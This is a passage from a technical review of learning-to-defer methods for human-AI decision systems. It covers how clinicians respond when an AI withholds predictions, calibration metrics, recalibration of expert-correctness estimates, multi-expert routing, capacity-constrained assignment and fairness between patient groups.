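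The table compares decisions about the conditions that the AI would have deferred.

| Decisions on deferred conditions (%) | No AI | AI defers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62 | 55 |
| Needed treatments missed | 31 | 42 |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40 | 41 |

The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing AI prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed in advance that it did not. The visible predictions may also have drawn attention to the other conditions.

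The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or boredom could account for part of the difference. The mechanism was also artificial, since it used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Still, an effect of this size could reverse a deferral decision. If the classifier is right on 58% of such conditions, it would defer based on the 62% human accuracy measured without AI, but keep the case based on the 55% measured with AI.

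The effect may fade as people get used to such systems. When the AI deferred, the share of needed treatments that clinicians missed rose by 13 percentage points among those who had never used a decision-support tool and by two points among those who had. The comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. But if familiarity explains the difference, an expert's probability of being right will change again during her first months with the system.

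The opposite results may arise because Bondi and colleagues' participants gave one answer per image, while Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw the AI's opinion on only some conditions. In a third experiment, by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), an AI delegated some cases to people. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reports that delegation improved both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew about it. So designers have no general correction to apply to answers collected without AI. The safest way to estimate $q_e(x)$ is from answers that experts give on deferred cases, with the same screen and message they will see in daily use.

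### Monitoring workers

Keeping $q_e(x)$ current requires a running record of when each person was right or wrong. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use these records to monitor individual workers, and say the records should be used only for the deferral decision. They also want experts to be able to override the system. When the system rates a person as less reliable, it gives more of her cases to the classifier, which leaves less human oversight if the classifier is wrong.

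The records would also be a poor measure of performance. The radiologist's average fell from 90% to 82.5% only because she was given harder cases. A colleague might have a higher average because the system sends him routine scans, having predicted he would be less accurate on hard ones. A manager comparing the two averages would draw the wrong conclusion.

The methods differ in how much information about an expert could be misused. FALCON needs only a count of the cases she has read since her shift began. The recurrent network needs her latest result and a running summary, both of which a hospital could delete at the end of the day. Training the network, however, takes a full history of someone's answers. A context set is a list of a person's right and wrong answers, and a competence profile lists her estimated accuracy on each disease in a form any manager could read.

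## Testing and correcting the predicted probabilities

A hospital can also use records of who was right on which case to check the system's estimates of its experts. As the first section explained, a system can pass the obvious check, calibration, by predicting an expert's average accuracy on every case, which doesn't help the hospital decide which cases to give her.

*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 ways of predicting yes-or-no outcomes from tables of data. One method, which predicted the overall average for every case, had the best average rank on a measure of calibration error. But only three methods did worse on log-loss, which also rewards telling cases apart.

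### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score rewards both calibration and separation. Let $u_i$ be the estimated probability that the expert is right on case $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - c_i)^2.$$

Lower is better, and stating the true probability gives the best expected score. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* derives the standard way to split it. Put all cases with the same estimate $u_m$ into one group. Let $w_m$ be the group's share of the cases, $a_m$ the expert's accuracy in it, and $\bar a$ her overall accuracy. The average squared error within the group is

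$$a_m(1-u_m)^2 + (1-a_m)u_m^2 = (u_m - a_m)^2 + a_m(1-a_m),$$

and averaging over the groups gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (u_m - a_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m w_m (a_m - \bar a)^2}_{\text{separation}} + \bar a(1-\bar a).$$

The last term depends only on the expert, so no estimate can change it.

Suppose an expert is right on 95 of 100 clear scans and 65 of 100 blurred ones, and the classifier gives its top answer a probability of 0.75 on all 200. The table compares three systems that estimate her chance of being right. The last term of the split is 0.16 for all three.

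| Estimates for clear and blurred scans | ECE | Miscalibration | Separation | Brier score | Correct final answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 | 160 |
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 170 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 170 |

The system with estimates of 0.80 and 0.50 is 15 points too low on every scan, but it makes the same decisions as the perfect system because its estimates fall on the correct sides of 0.75. It is also easy to correct by adding 0.15 to each estimate, which gives 0.95 and 0.65. This kind of correction can't help the system that always gives 0.80, because its estimates would still be the same for every scan.

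Brier scores for different experts aren't directly comparable. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting which questions a language model will get right, points out that always stating the expert's average accuracy $\bar a$ scores $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, which is 0.16 for an expert who is right 80% of the time and 0.0475 for one who is right 95% of the time. Reporting the improvement on that baseline is fairer. The perfect system in the table scores 0.1375, a 14% improvement on 0.16. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) adds that a low score doesn't prove good calibration. A system that always states 1.00 for the 95% expert scores 0.05, far below the perfect system's 0.1375, although it overestimates her accuracy by five percentage points.

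### Pooled results hide errors about individuals

Suppose one expert is right on 90% of cases and another on 70%, and the system gives both a 0.80 probability of being right on every case. Over 100 cases each, it predicts 160 right answers and the experts give 160, so the predictions look perfectly calibrated when the two experts are pooled. But the estimate is 10 points too low for the stronger expert and 10 points too high for the weaker one. If the classifier is right on 75% of each expert's cases, the system defers all 200 cases to the experts and gets 160 right. With correct estimates, it would let the classifier decide the weaker expert's cases and get 165 right.

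Averaging the experts' separate ECEs can also hide a bad estimate for one of them. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) simulated four experts on CIFAR-10, one of whom always guessed, and raised the accuracy of the other three on half of the classes from 20% to 95%. With the softmax loss, the ECE for the guessing expert rose almost in step with the others' accuracy, although that expert had not changed. With the one-vs-all loss, that ECE stayed low.

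This happens because the softmax estimates share a denominator. If $s_e$ is the deferral output for expert $e$, the estimate of her correctness probability is $s_e / (1 - \sum_j s_j)$, where $j$ runs over all the experts. If two experts have true probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50, their ideal outputs are 0.375 and 0.208, which leaves 0.417 for the classes. If training raises the stronger expert's output to 0.425 and lowers the classes' total by the same amount, the estimate for the weaker expert rises from 0.50 to 0.57, even though her own output has not changed.

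A hospital has to test calibration separately for each expert, and for each kind of case where that expert's accuracy may differ.

### How many cases a test needs

If an expert's true accuracy is 80%, her measured accuracy on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / n}$. For 50 cases that is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 69% to 91%. A test of that size can't reliably distinguish an expert whose accuracy is 75% from one whose accuracy is 85%.

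Narrowing the 95% interval to plus or minus five points takes about 250 cases. A full test needs roughly that many in each range of estimated probability, though 75 are enough where the expert is right 95% of the time. With five ranges of 250 cases each, the expert would have to answer 1,250 cases, which takes about 42 hours at two minutes per case. If a department tests ten experts in five ranges each, it can expect two or three of the 50 results to fall outside their 95% intervals by chance alone.

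A simpler first test compares the number of cases an expert got right with the sum of the system's estimated probabilities that she would be right. With 100 cases, this would detect a 10-point error like those above about seven times in ten. It can't detect errors that cancel out because the estimates are too high on some of her cases and too low on others.

### Why binned ECE reads high on small samples

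ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction, so chance errors in different bins don't cancel. Suppose the system's estimates are exactly right, and an audit has ten bins of 50 cases, with the expert's true accuracy close to 80% in every bin. Her measured accuracy in each bin will miss the true value by 4.5 points on average, so the ECE will be about 4.5% even though the true error is zero. That is higher than the 3.01% quoted earlier for one-vs-all, which came from 10,000 test images. With 500 cases per bin, the ECE would be about 1.4%.

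The bias also depends on the expert's accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) shows that, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, the bias falls as accuracy rises above 50%. With 50 cases per bin, perfectly calibrated estimates for an expert who is right 95% of the time would show an average gap of only 2.5 points. Estimates for a less accurate expert would look worse calibrated even if they were perfect too.

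Binning can also make the calibration error look too small, because estimates that are too high and too low can cancel within a bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that, with unlimited data, binning can only understate the error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that, on limited samples, the binned estimate can be too high or too low. For an audit of a few hundred cases, overstating the error is probably the larger worry.

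Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a correction to one part of the data, apply it to the rest, and measure how much the loss falls. A correction that has only fitted noise won't reduce the loss on new cases, so on average this method doesn't overstate the error. It may understate the error if the correction is poor.

Another option is to measure only the errors that could affect a decision. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) defines the cutoff calibration error as the largest gap between predicted and actual right answers over any interval of estimates, divided by the total number of cases. Suppose the largest gap in an audit of 200 cases is between 0.70 and 0.80, where the estimates add up to 30 right answers but the expert gave 24. The cutoff error is then 6/200,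 or 3%. Rossellini and colleagues prove that a correction that keeps the estimates in the same order can reduce the decision loss by at most twice this error. In this example, if the classifier's probability is the same on every case, the bound is six correct answers per 100 cases. Unlike ECE, the cutoff error can be estimated reliably from a finite sample even when every case has a slightly different estimate.

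### Correcting the estimates

When a test finds a consistent error, the hospital can often correct it without retraining the network. It fits a curve that turns each estimate $u$ into a better one, using cases that played no part in training. Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, needs only two numbers:

$$u' = \sigma\!\left(a + b \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a$ moves all the estimates up or down, and $b$ spreads them out or pulls them together. For an overconfident system, $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$ would turn 0.90 into 0.75 and 0.60 into 0.55. For the system in the table whose estimates were 15 points too low, $a = 0.62$ and $b = 1.68$ recover the correct values. Beta calibration adds a third number, so it can correct high and low estimates that are off by different amounts.

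Isotonic regression assumes only that higher estimates go with higher accuracy. It sorts the cases by estimate and merges neighbouring groups until accuracy never falls as the estimate rises. Suppose an expert was right on 12 of 20 cases with an estimate of 0.60, 11 of 20 at 0.70 and 17 of 20 at 0.80. Accuracy falls between the first two groups, so the method merges them and gives both 23/40, or 0.575. The 0.80 group gets 0.85. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more data, and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that it can overfit small samples. Merging also removes differences between cases that may have been real.

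In theory, isotonic regression is the safer choice. Rossellini and colleagues prove a limit on its cutoff error that holds for any data, and give an example where logistic scaling fails even with unlimited data because it can't fit the shape of the true curve. Most practical evidence, however, favours smooth curves. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 2,000 experiments and judged each correction by how much it improved the Brier score. This is a fair test because a correction can't improve separation, so any gain must come from calibration, and any loss of separation worsens the score. On yes-or-no tasks, the three best methods on average were logistic scaling, beta calibration and a closely related method. Methods based on bins often reduced ECE but made the predictions worse overall.

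Even a good correction method can make predictions worse if they are already close to well calibrated. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's experiments, beta calibration improved log-loss 67% of the time and logistic scaling only half of the time, and the strongest models often got worse. Both studies corrected classifiers' predictions. The ranking of methods has not been tested on predictions of human correctness, where each expert supplies far fewer answers, but scarce data should favour the methods with the fewest parameters.

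### Sharing a correction between experts

Fifty answers per expert may be too few to estimate even two numbers for each person. A hospital can instead fit one $b$ to the whole group and fit only the shift $a_e$ separately for each expert. Medical researchers make a similar adjustment when they apply a risk model to new patients. For example, *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* updates stroke models by changing a single constant.

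A single shift is still noisy, so it helps to pull it towards the group's value. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) does this for a different statistical problem, because separate corrections are unstable in small groups. In its simplest form the rule is

$$a_e' = a_{\text{group}} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v_e}\,(\hat a_e - a_{\text{group}}),$$

where $\hat a_e$ is the shift fitted to her answers alone, $v_e$ is its sampling variance, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true shifts between experts.

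Suppose the system assigned an expert 0.80 on 50 cases and she got 34 right (68%). Her own shift is −0.63 on the log-odds scale, with a sampling variance of about 0.09. If the group needs no correction and $\tau^2$ is also 0.09, the system applies half of her shift, and the estimate falls to about 0.74. If she had got 340 out of 500 right, it would fall to 0.69. $\tau^2$ must be estimated from how much the experts' fitted shifts vary beyond chance, so a department with only four or five radiologists can estimate it only roughly.

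### Why the original softmax estimate is hard to correct

A correctness head with a sigmoid output is easy to correct because its value is always between 0 and 1 and it has a separate score for each expert. The logistic formula can use that score directly as the log-odds. Verma and colleagues suggest a variant that gives each expert's part of the one-vs-all loss its own temperature, which divides the score and so corresponds to $1/b$.

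The original softmax estimate can exceed 1, and a value such as 1.22 has no log-odds. Rounding it down to 1 gives infinite log-odds and also gives the same value to cases that the network had ranked differently. In Verma and Nalisnick's simulation, this would affect 39.4% of the test images. They write in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that they know of no general way to fit a correction to these estimates. With a single expert, a hospital could treat the unrounded value as a ranking score and fit an isotonic curve to it. With several experts, each expert's score also depends on the network's outputs for the others, because the scores share a denominator, so a curve fitted to one expert's results alone would miss part of the error.

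### Which errors change the outcome

If an error puts the expert's predicted probability of being right on the wrong side of the classifier's, the chance of a correct decision falls by the gap between her true probability and the classifier's, whatever the size of the error. Other errors don't change the chance of a correct decision. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for yes-or-no decisions with a threshold. In the table, the classifier's probability is 0.75.

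| True probability that the expert is right | Estimate | Error in points | Decision | Correct answers lost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.99 | 14 | Defer (correct) | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 11 | Keep (wrong) | 10 |
| 0.76 | 0.70 | 6 | Keep (wrong) | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 16 | Defer (wrong) | 15 |

If an error in the expert's predicted probability of being right leads to the wrong choice between expert and classifier, the classifier's probability of being right lies between the expert's predicted and true probabilities. The wrong choice therefore lowers the chance of a correct decision by no more than the size of the error. Errors in the classifier's probability also matter. If both predicted probabilities are five points too high, the choice stays the same, but correcting only one of them could make the choice worse.

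Correcting the curve can't recover what a system loses by giving different cases the same estimate. For the expert who is right on 95% of clear scans and 65% of blurred ones, a constant 0.80 is already calibrated, yet it costs five correct answers per 100. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a formula for the least that such hidden variation must cost. If the average accuracy $\bar a$ in a group of cases with the same estimate is above the threshold $t$, and the true probabilities in the group have variance $V$, the loss per case is at least

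$$V - (1 - \bar a)(\bar a - t),$$

or zero if this is negative. Here that is $0.0225 - 0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.0125$, or 1.25 answers per 100. When this figure is large, the hospital needs a better correctness model rather than a better curve. In experiments on language tasks, their estimates identified the cases where further training was worth its cost.

Adding the classifier's output to the correctness model's inputs is a simple improvement. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the model then no longer has to infer the threshold from the case itself. Madras and colleagues' early system included this input, but most systems don't.

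### A random audit

The most direct test is to draw cases at random before the system decides who answers them, and have both the classifier and an expert answer every one. Deferred cases alone are not enough, because they leave out the cases the system assigned to the classifier, where it may be underestimating the expert. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* similarly requires that the cases used to assess experts come from the same distribution as live cases. Each case also needs a reference label that the expert being tested did not help set.

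Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a week, audits 5% of them, and divides those 50 cases evenly among ten experts. After ten weeks each expert has answered 50 cases, enough to catch only gross errors. After a year each has answered 260, enough to measure her overall accuracy to within about five points. To learn more from the same effort, the hospital can sample cases at three times the usual rate when the two probabilities are close, and count each of those cases as a third of a case in the averages.

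Because the expert and the classifier both answer every audited case, the audit also tests the system's decisions about which cases to defer. Suppose the system would have left 200 of these cases to the classifier, and that only the expert was right on 26 of them and only the classifier on 14. Deferring all 200 to the expert would have gained 12 correct answers, or six percentage points, with a standard error of about three. That is fairly good evidence that the system underestimates its experts' accuracy on some of the cases it leaves to the classifier. The hospital can then look for a type of case that accounts for most of the 26.

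The results should appear separately for each expert, for each important subgroup of cases, and for each period, with the number of cases and a margin of error beside every figure. Splitting them in all three ways at once would leave too few cases in each group. Ten experts, four subgroups and four quarters make 160 groups, with about 16 of the year's 2,600 audited cases in each. Accuracy estimated from a quarter's 650 cases, pooled over experts, has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a five-point fall from one quarter to the next, but finding out whose accuracy fell would take a larger sample from each expert.

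## Choosing between the AI and several experts

Once a system has a tested estimate for each expert, it can choose between colleagues as well as between a person and the classifier. Verma and colleagues show that the fewest errors come from finding the expert with the highest $q_e(x)$ and deferring to her if that probability is at least $p(x)$. If experts charge different fees, the system first subtracts each person's fee $c_e$, and it considers only the set $D$ of people on duty:

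$$e^*(x) = \arg\max_{e \in D}\,\bigl[q_e(x) - c_e\bigr].$$

The case goes to $e^*$ if her probability of being right minus her fee is at least $p(x)$. Suppose the classifier's top answer has probability 0.75. A senior radiologist has a 0.92 chance of being right and a fee of 0.10, and a junior colleague has a 0.88 chance and a fee of 0.03. After fees they score 0.82 and 0.85, so the junior gets the case. If the junior is off duty, the case goes to the senior, because 0.82 is still above 0.75.

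A larger team also gives the system more chances to overestimate someone. Suppose ten experts are each right on 80% of a certain kind of case, and the system estimates each expert's accuracy from 50 past answers, with a standard error of 5.7 points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 89% on average. If a classifier is right on 85% of these cases, the system will usually still assign them to an expert who is right on 80%. Pulling each estimate towards the group's average removes most of this error.

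### One correctness output per expert

Verma and colleagues extended both of the standard losses to several experts. The softmax version has one deferral output $s_{\perp,e}$ for each expert:

$$L = -\log s_y(x) - \sum_e \mathbb{1}[m_e = y]\,\log s_{\perp,e}(x).$$

The one-vs-all version gives each expert a separate head that predicts whether she will be correct. The one-vs-all and softmax losses are both consistent, but with softmax an error in the estimate for one expert also affects the estimates for the others.

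In a simulation on CIFAR-10, every expert was right on 70% of images from five classes and guessed on images from the other five. As Verma and colleagues raised the number of identical experts from 4 to 20, the average ECE stayed at about 2% with one-vs-all and about 4.5% with softmax. One-vs-all was also more accurate with up to 12 experts, but softmax was more accurate with 20. Because the experts were identical, the choice between them made no difference to expected accuracy, so this test probably understates the harm that poor estimates do when experts have different strengths.

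Verma and colleagues also tested teams of two to ten simulated experts on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. Each expert added to a team was more accurate than the one before. On the lesions and galaxies, the softmax system was sometimes less accurate than a classifier alone, but the one-vs-all system never was.

### Why adding experts can hurt

*When More Experts Hurt* shows that adding experts can, in practice, make the classifier underfit, meaning that it fails to learn patterns that the data support. In theory, adding experts should never make the best possible system worse, because that system could ignore them.

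The cause is easiest to see in the softmax loss. With one expert, the ideal class outputs are the true class probabilities divided by $1 + q(x)$. With several experts, they are

$$s_k(x) = \frac{\eta_k(x)}{1 + \sum_e q_e(x)}.$$

Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and every expert is right 80% of the time. The ideal outputs for the classes are 0.42 and 0.14 with one expert, and 0.044 and 0.015 with twenty. The more probable class still has the higher output, so the loss remains consistent, but the gap has shrunk from 0.28 to 0.03, and a network trained on limited data can easily get the order wrong.

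The proposed remedy is a loss called PiCCE, for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". On each training case, it looks only at the experts who were right and keeps the one with the highest deferral score, $\hat e$:

$$L_{\text{PiCCE}} = -\log s_y(x) - \log s_{\perp,\hat e}(x).$$

If nobody was right, the second term disappears. The denominator for the class outputs becomes one plus the probability that at least one expert is right, so it can't exceed 2. In the example, the gap between the two classes therefore stays at 0.25 or more, however many experts are added. Choosing the highest-scoring expert without checking whether she was right would also keep the denominator small, but the loss would jump whenever the top score passed from someone who was right to someone who was wrong, which gradient-based training can't handle.

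The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers, averaged over three runs. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the simulated experts specialised in dogs. Each was right on 85% of images of five breeds and 75% of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. The mouse bone images have answers from real annotators.

| Dataset | Experts | Softmax | Softmax with PiCCE | One-vs-all | One-vs-all with PiCCE |
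|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simulated experts | 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| | 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
| Mouse bone, real annotators | 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| | 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |

The effect is much smaller with real annotators than with simulated experts, but it is in the same direction. A system with eight annotators performed worse than one with two when trained with the standard losses, but better when trained with PiCCE.

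A likely reason one-vs-all did so badly on ImageNet is that the classes and the experts share most of the network, so with twenty experts much of the training goes into predicting which experts will be right. The classifier still decided 84% of the images in that test, so its own mistakes account for most of the errors. The shrinking outputs don't directly explain the result, because one-vs-all's ideal class outputs equal the true class probabilities however many experts there are.

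PiCCE gives a valid correctness probability only for the best expert on each case, which is a drawback for any department with a rota. Suppose expert A is right on 90% of a kind of case and expert B on 80%, with independent errors. B's output is trained to predict the cases where A was wrong and B was right. In the one-vs-all version, the estimate for B would be $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. When A is off duty, the system would send B almost none of these cases.

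The consistency proof also needs a condition on how the experts' errors overlap. When an expert is added to any group of colleagues, the chance that at least one of them is right must rise most if the added expert is the best one. For example, if C is right on 84 cases in 100, A is right on the same 84 plus one more, and B is right on only 60, including ten that C misses, then A is the best expert. But adding A to C covers only one more case, while adding B covers ten more, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the method may still work.

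Montreuil and colleagues proposed separate correctness heads, which avoid both the underfitting and the missing estimates. They point out that the best decision depends only on the most probable class and the most valuable expert, so classes and experts do not need to share one set of probabilities.

### Sending the case to the expert who can separate the likely answers

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* avoids the underfitting problem by not training a deferral network. Instead, it uses conformal prediction to build a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the simplest version, the system takes held-out cases with known answers and records the probability the classifier gave to each true answer. It then finds the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities exceed. On a new case, every answer with a probability above the cut-off goes into the set $\Gamma(x)$.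 If the cut-off is 0.15 and the classifier gives melanoma 0.50, an ordinary mole 0.35 and everything else less than 0.15, the set contains only melanoma and ordinary mole.

If the set has one answer, the system uses it. If it has several, the case goes to the expert with the highest "segregativity", which measures how well she tells those answers apart:

$$\varsigma_e(\Gamma) = \frac{\text{past cases with } y \in \Gamma \text{ and } m_e = y}{\text{past cases with } y \in \Gamma \text{ and } m_e \in \Gamma}.$$

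An expert who is poor at other diseases can still win the case if she rarely confuses melanomas with moles.

The table compares this method with the most accurate trained system on each dataset. The ranges cover three classifiers. The nine skin lesion experts were simulated, and the photograph dataset combines real people's answers with simulated answers for the training images.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy (%) | Cases deferred (%) | Answers needed per expert |
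|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | Best trained system | 99.6 | 100 | 50,000 |
| | Conformal routing | 99.2–99.5 | 49–64 | 1,500 |
| Skin lesions | Best trained system | 89.2–90.2 | 7–15 | 8,000 |
| | Conformal routing | 89.6–90.8 | 32–39 | 840 |

The saving of up to 91.3% in expert answers was measured on the photographs, compared with a system trained from scratch. The saving is about 87% compared with a system that starts from a pretrained classifier.

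On skin lesions, conformal routing needs about 64,000 fewer set-up answers across the nine experts than the trained system. It then defers roughly one more case in every four, partly because the trained system also improved its classifier. After about 260,000 cases, the extra readings would equal the set-up answers saved. For a small clinic, or one whose staff change often, conformal routing clearly requires less expert work.

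Like a confusion matrix, the method assumes that an expert is equally good on all cases of the same class, and it can fail when this isn't true. If the chosen coverage rate is very high, the set contains nearly every answer, so the case goes to whoever is most accurate overall. Some versions can produce an empty set, which may mean that the classifier is very unsure or very confident, depending on how the method scores answers.

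The formula also ignores past cases where the expert's answer was outside the set. Suppose two experts have each diagnosed 40 cases, all of them melanomas or moles. Expert A named one of those two on 38 cases and was right on 34, so she scores 0.89. Expert B named another disease on 16 cases and was right on 23 of the other 24, so she scores 0.96. The method picks B, although she was right on only 23 of the 40 cases and A was right on 34. Asking experts to choose only from the listed answers would probably reduce this problem. The method also never compares the expert with the classifier, so it defers an ambiguous case even when no expert on duty is likely to do better.

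### Asking a group

If a second or third opinion is easy to get, the system can consult several experts. Verma and colleagues choose the group using conformal prediction, which usually produces a set of possible answers but here produces a set of experts. In their first version, the system takes each held-out case and adds up the experts' estimated probabilities of being right, from highest to lowest, until it has included everyone who was right. It sets the target at the total that is enough for 90% of those cases. On a new case, it adds experts, again from the highest probability down, until their total reaches the target.

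A few lucky guesses make this method choose groups that are too large. If four experts have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 and only the first two are right, the total is 1.7. If the fourth also guesses correctly, the total is 2.5, because it now includes all four experts. Such cases raise the target. The second version in effect includes every expert whose probability is above a single cut-off, set to limit the share of correct experts left out.

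Verma and colleagues tested the groups on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts who voted on the answer. When only one or two of the ten knew the class, the conformal groups were right about 90% of the time. A vote among the five highest-ranked experts was right less than 80% of the time, because the others outvoted those who knew. When three or more knew the class, the two methods did equally well. A majority vote counts every member equally, even though the system has already estimated each one's reliability. Merging answers by Bayes' rule uses those estimates.

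### When the best expert is busy

Nguyen and colleagues limit each person's share of cases during training, but a department may also have limits that change from day to day.

Suppose expert A would be right with probability 0.95 on case 1 and 0.90 on case 2, while expert B would be right with probability 0.90 on case 1 and 0.60 on case 2. Each expert can take only one case. A system that handles the cases in order, giving each to the best available expert, assigns case 1 to A and case 2 to B. The expected number of correct answers is then $0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55$. Swapping the assignments raises it to $0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80$, because A's advantage over B is 0.05 on case 1 and 0.30 on case 2.

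Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove a general version of this. If each expert (or AI model) must handle a fixed share of the cases, the best assignment gives every case to whoever has the highest

$$q_e(x) - \lambda_e,$$

where $\lambda_e$ is a price on expert $e$'s time. The price works like a fee, but it comes from the shortage of her time instead of from her salary. In the example, a price of 0.10 for A and zero for B is enough. On case 1, A scores 0.85 and B 0.90, so B gets it. On case 2, A scores 0.80 and B 0.60, so A gets it.

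The right penalty for choosing each expert isn't known in advance, so Wu and colleagues adjust the penalties as cases arrive. If an expert should get 25% of the cases, each case she receives adds 0.75 to a running total, and each case that goes elsewhere subtracts 0.25, down to a minimum of zero. The penalty for choosing her is proportional to that total. In tests that included human annotators, this method did better than assigning cases at random in the same proportions.

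When a department has its whole worklist in the morning, it can compare all the possible assignments of cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) does this for batches of cases and weights some errors more heavily than others. The paper tests its method on fraud detection with simulated experts.

Routing can also give people a very uneven mix of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied 226 people classifying deferred images of galaxies. Participants became less accurate on the common class when it made up most of the images.

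### Queues and late answers

A limit on the number of cases doesn't capture the cost of waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a language model that either answers a question itself or sends it to a queue for human experts. If an error costs 1, the system defers when

$$1 - p(x) > c + w(b),$$

where $c$ is the cost of a review and $w(b)$ is the extra waiting that one more case causes when $b$ cases are already in the queue.

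In the experiments, each review carries a penalty of 0.25, each case in the queue adds a penalty of 0.03 per round, and the experts finish a case in 35% of rounds. For the last question of a session, with an empty queue, $w$ is about 0.06, so the system should defer to an expert if the model's chance of being right is below 0.69. With five cases in the queue, the new case adds about 16 rounds of waiting, so $w$ is 0.48 and the threshold falls to 0.27. A question that would go to an expert when the queue is empty may therefore stay with the AI when the queue is long.

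The system also has to learn how reliable the model is. It gets the correct answer only for questions it defers, and only after an expert reaches them in the queue. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of question, it stops deferring those questions and never gets the answers that would correct the estimate. The proposed algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews come in. Early on, this makes it defer more questions than it needs to, and the experts' reviews provide the data to improve the estimate.

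The tests used two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, with two small language models. The model answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. On the medical questions, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A system that treated confidence as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version of the new algorithm. On the mathematics problems, where confidence was more informative, that system was competitive with the standard version of KL-PBD.

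The experts in these tests were simulated and always right, so the algorithm learns $p(x)$ and sets $q_e(x)$ to 1. With a real expert, the rule would defer only when $q_e(x) - p(x)$ exceeds $c + w(b)$. If she is right 85% of the time, the threshold on $p(x)$ with an empty queue drops from 0.69 to 0.54. Her mistakes would also enter the feedback as if they were correct answers, so the system would misestimate the language model's accuracy.

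### When one group of patients gets the weaker expert

The assignment with the fewest errors can be much less accurate for one group of patients than for another. Suppose two groups have 100 scans each, and experts A and B can each read 100. A is right on 95% of the first group's scans and 90% of the second's, while B is right on 75% and 80%. A's advantage over B is larger in the first group, so the best assignment gives A all of that group's scans and B all of the second group's. This gets 175 of the 200 scans right, but accuracy is 95% for the first group and 80% for the second. If each expert read half of each group, accuracy would be 85% for both groups, but the total would fall by five to 170.

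Deferral can also create a gap when neither the classifier nor the expert treats the groups unequally. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives an example with two people in each group, where the classifier and the expert are each right half the time. In the first group they are right about different people, so deferral can get both people right. In the second, switching between them gains nothing. No fair deferral system built from this classifier and expert can be right more than half the time, so requiring equality would take away the first group's gain without helping the second.

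Madras and colleagues deal with such gaps by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty averages the differences between the two groups in the rate of false alarms and the rate of missed cases, and a weight sets its importance relative to accuracy. They tested this on records of criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute, and on health insurance records, with age as the protected attribute. When the simulated expert was strongly biased, the system deferred at different rates for the two groups to offset the bias.

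In another test, they made the simulated expert unreliable for one part of the population by reversing 30% of the decisions about younger defendants, or about male patients. The system sent fewer of those cases to the expert and more of the others. The most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy for the worst-served subgroup, so fairness and accuracy improved together. However, this test had only one expert, who could take any number of cases. In the example with two radiologists, the conflict arises because A can't read everything.

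*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that Madras and colleagues' method needs to know each patient's group when it makes a decision, and a hospital may not record this information or may not be allowed to use it. It also notes that existing benchmarks for medical imaging don't test fairness, deferral and workload limits together.

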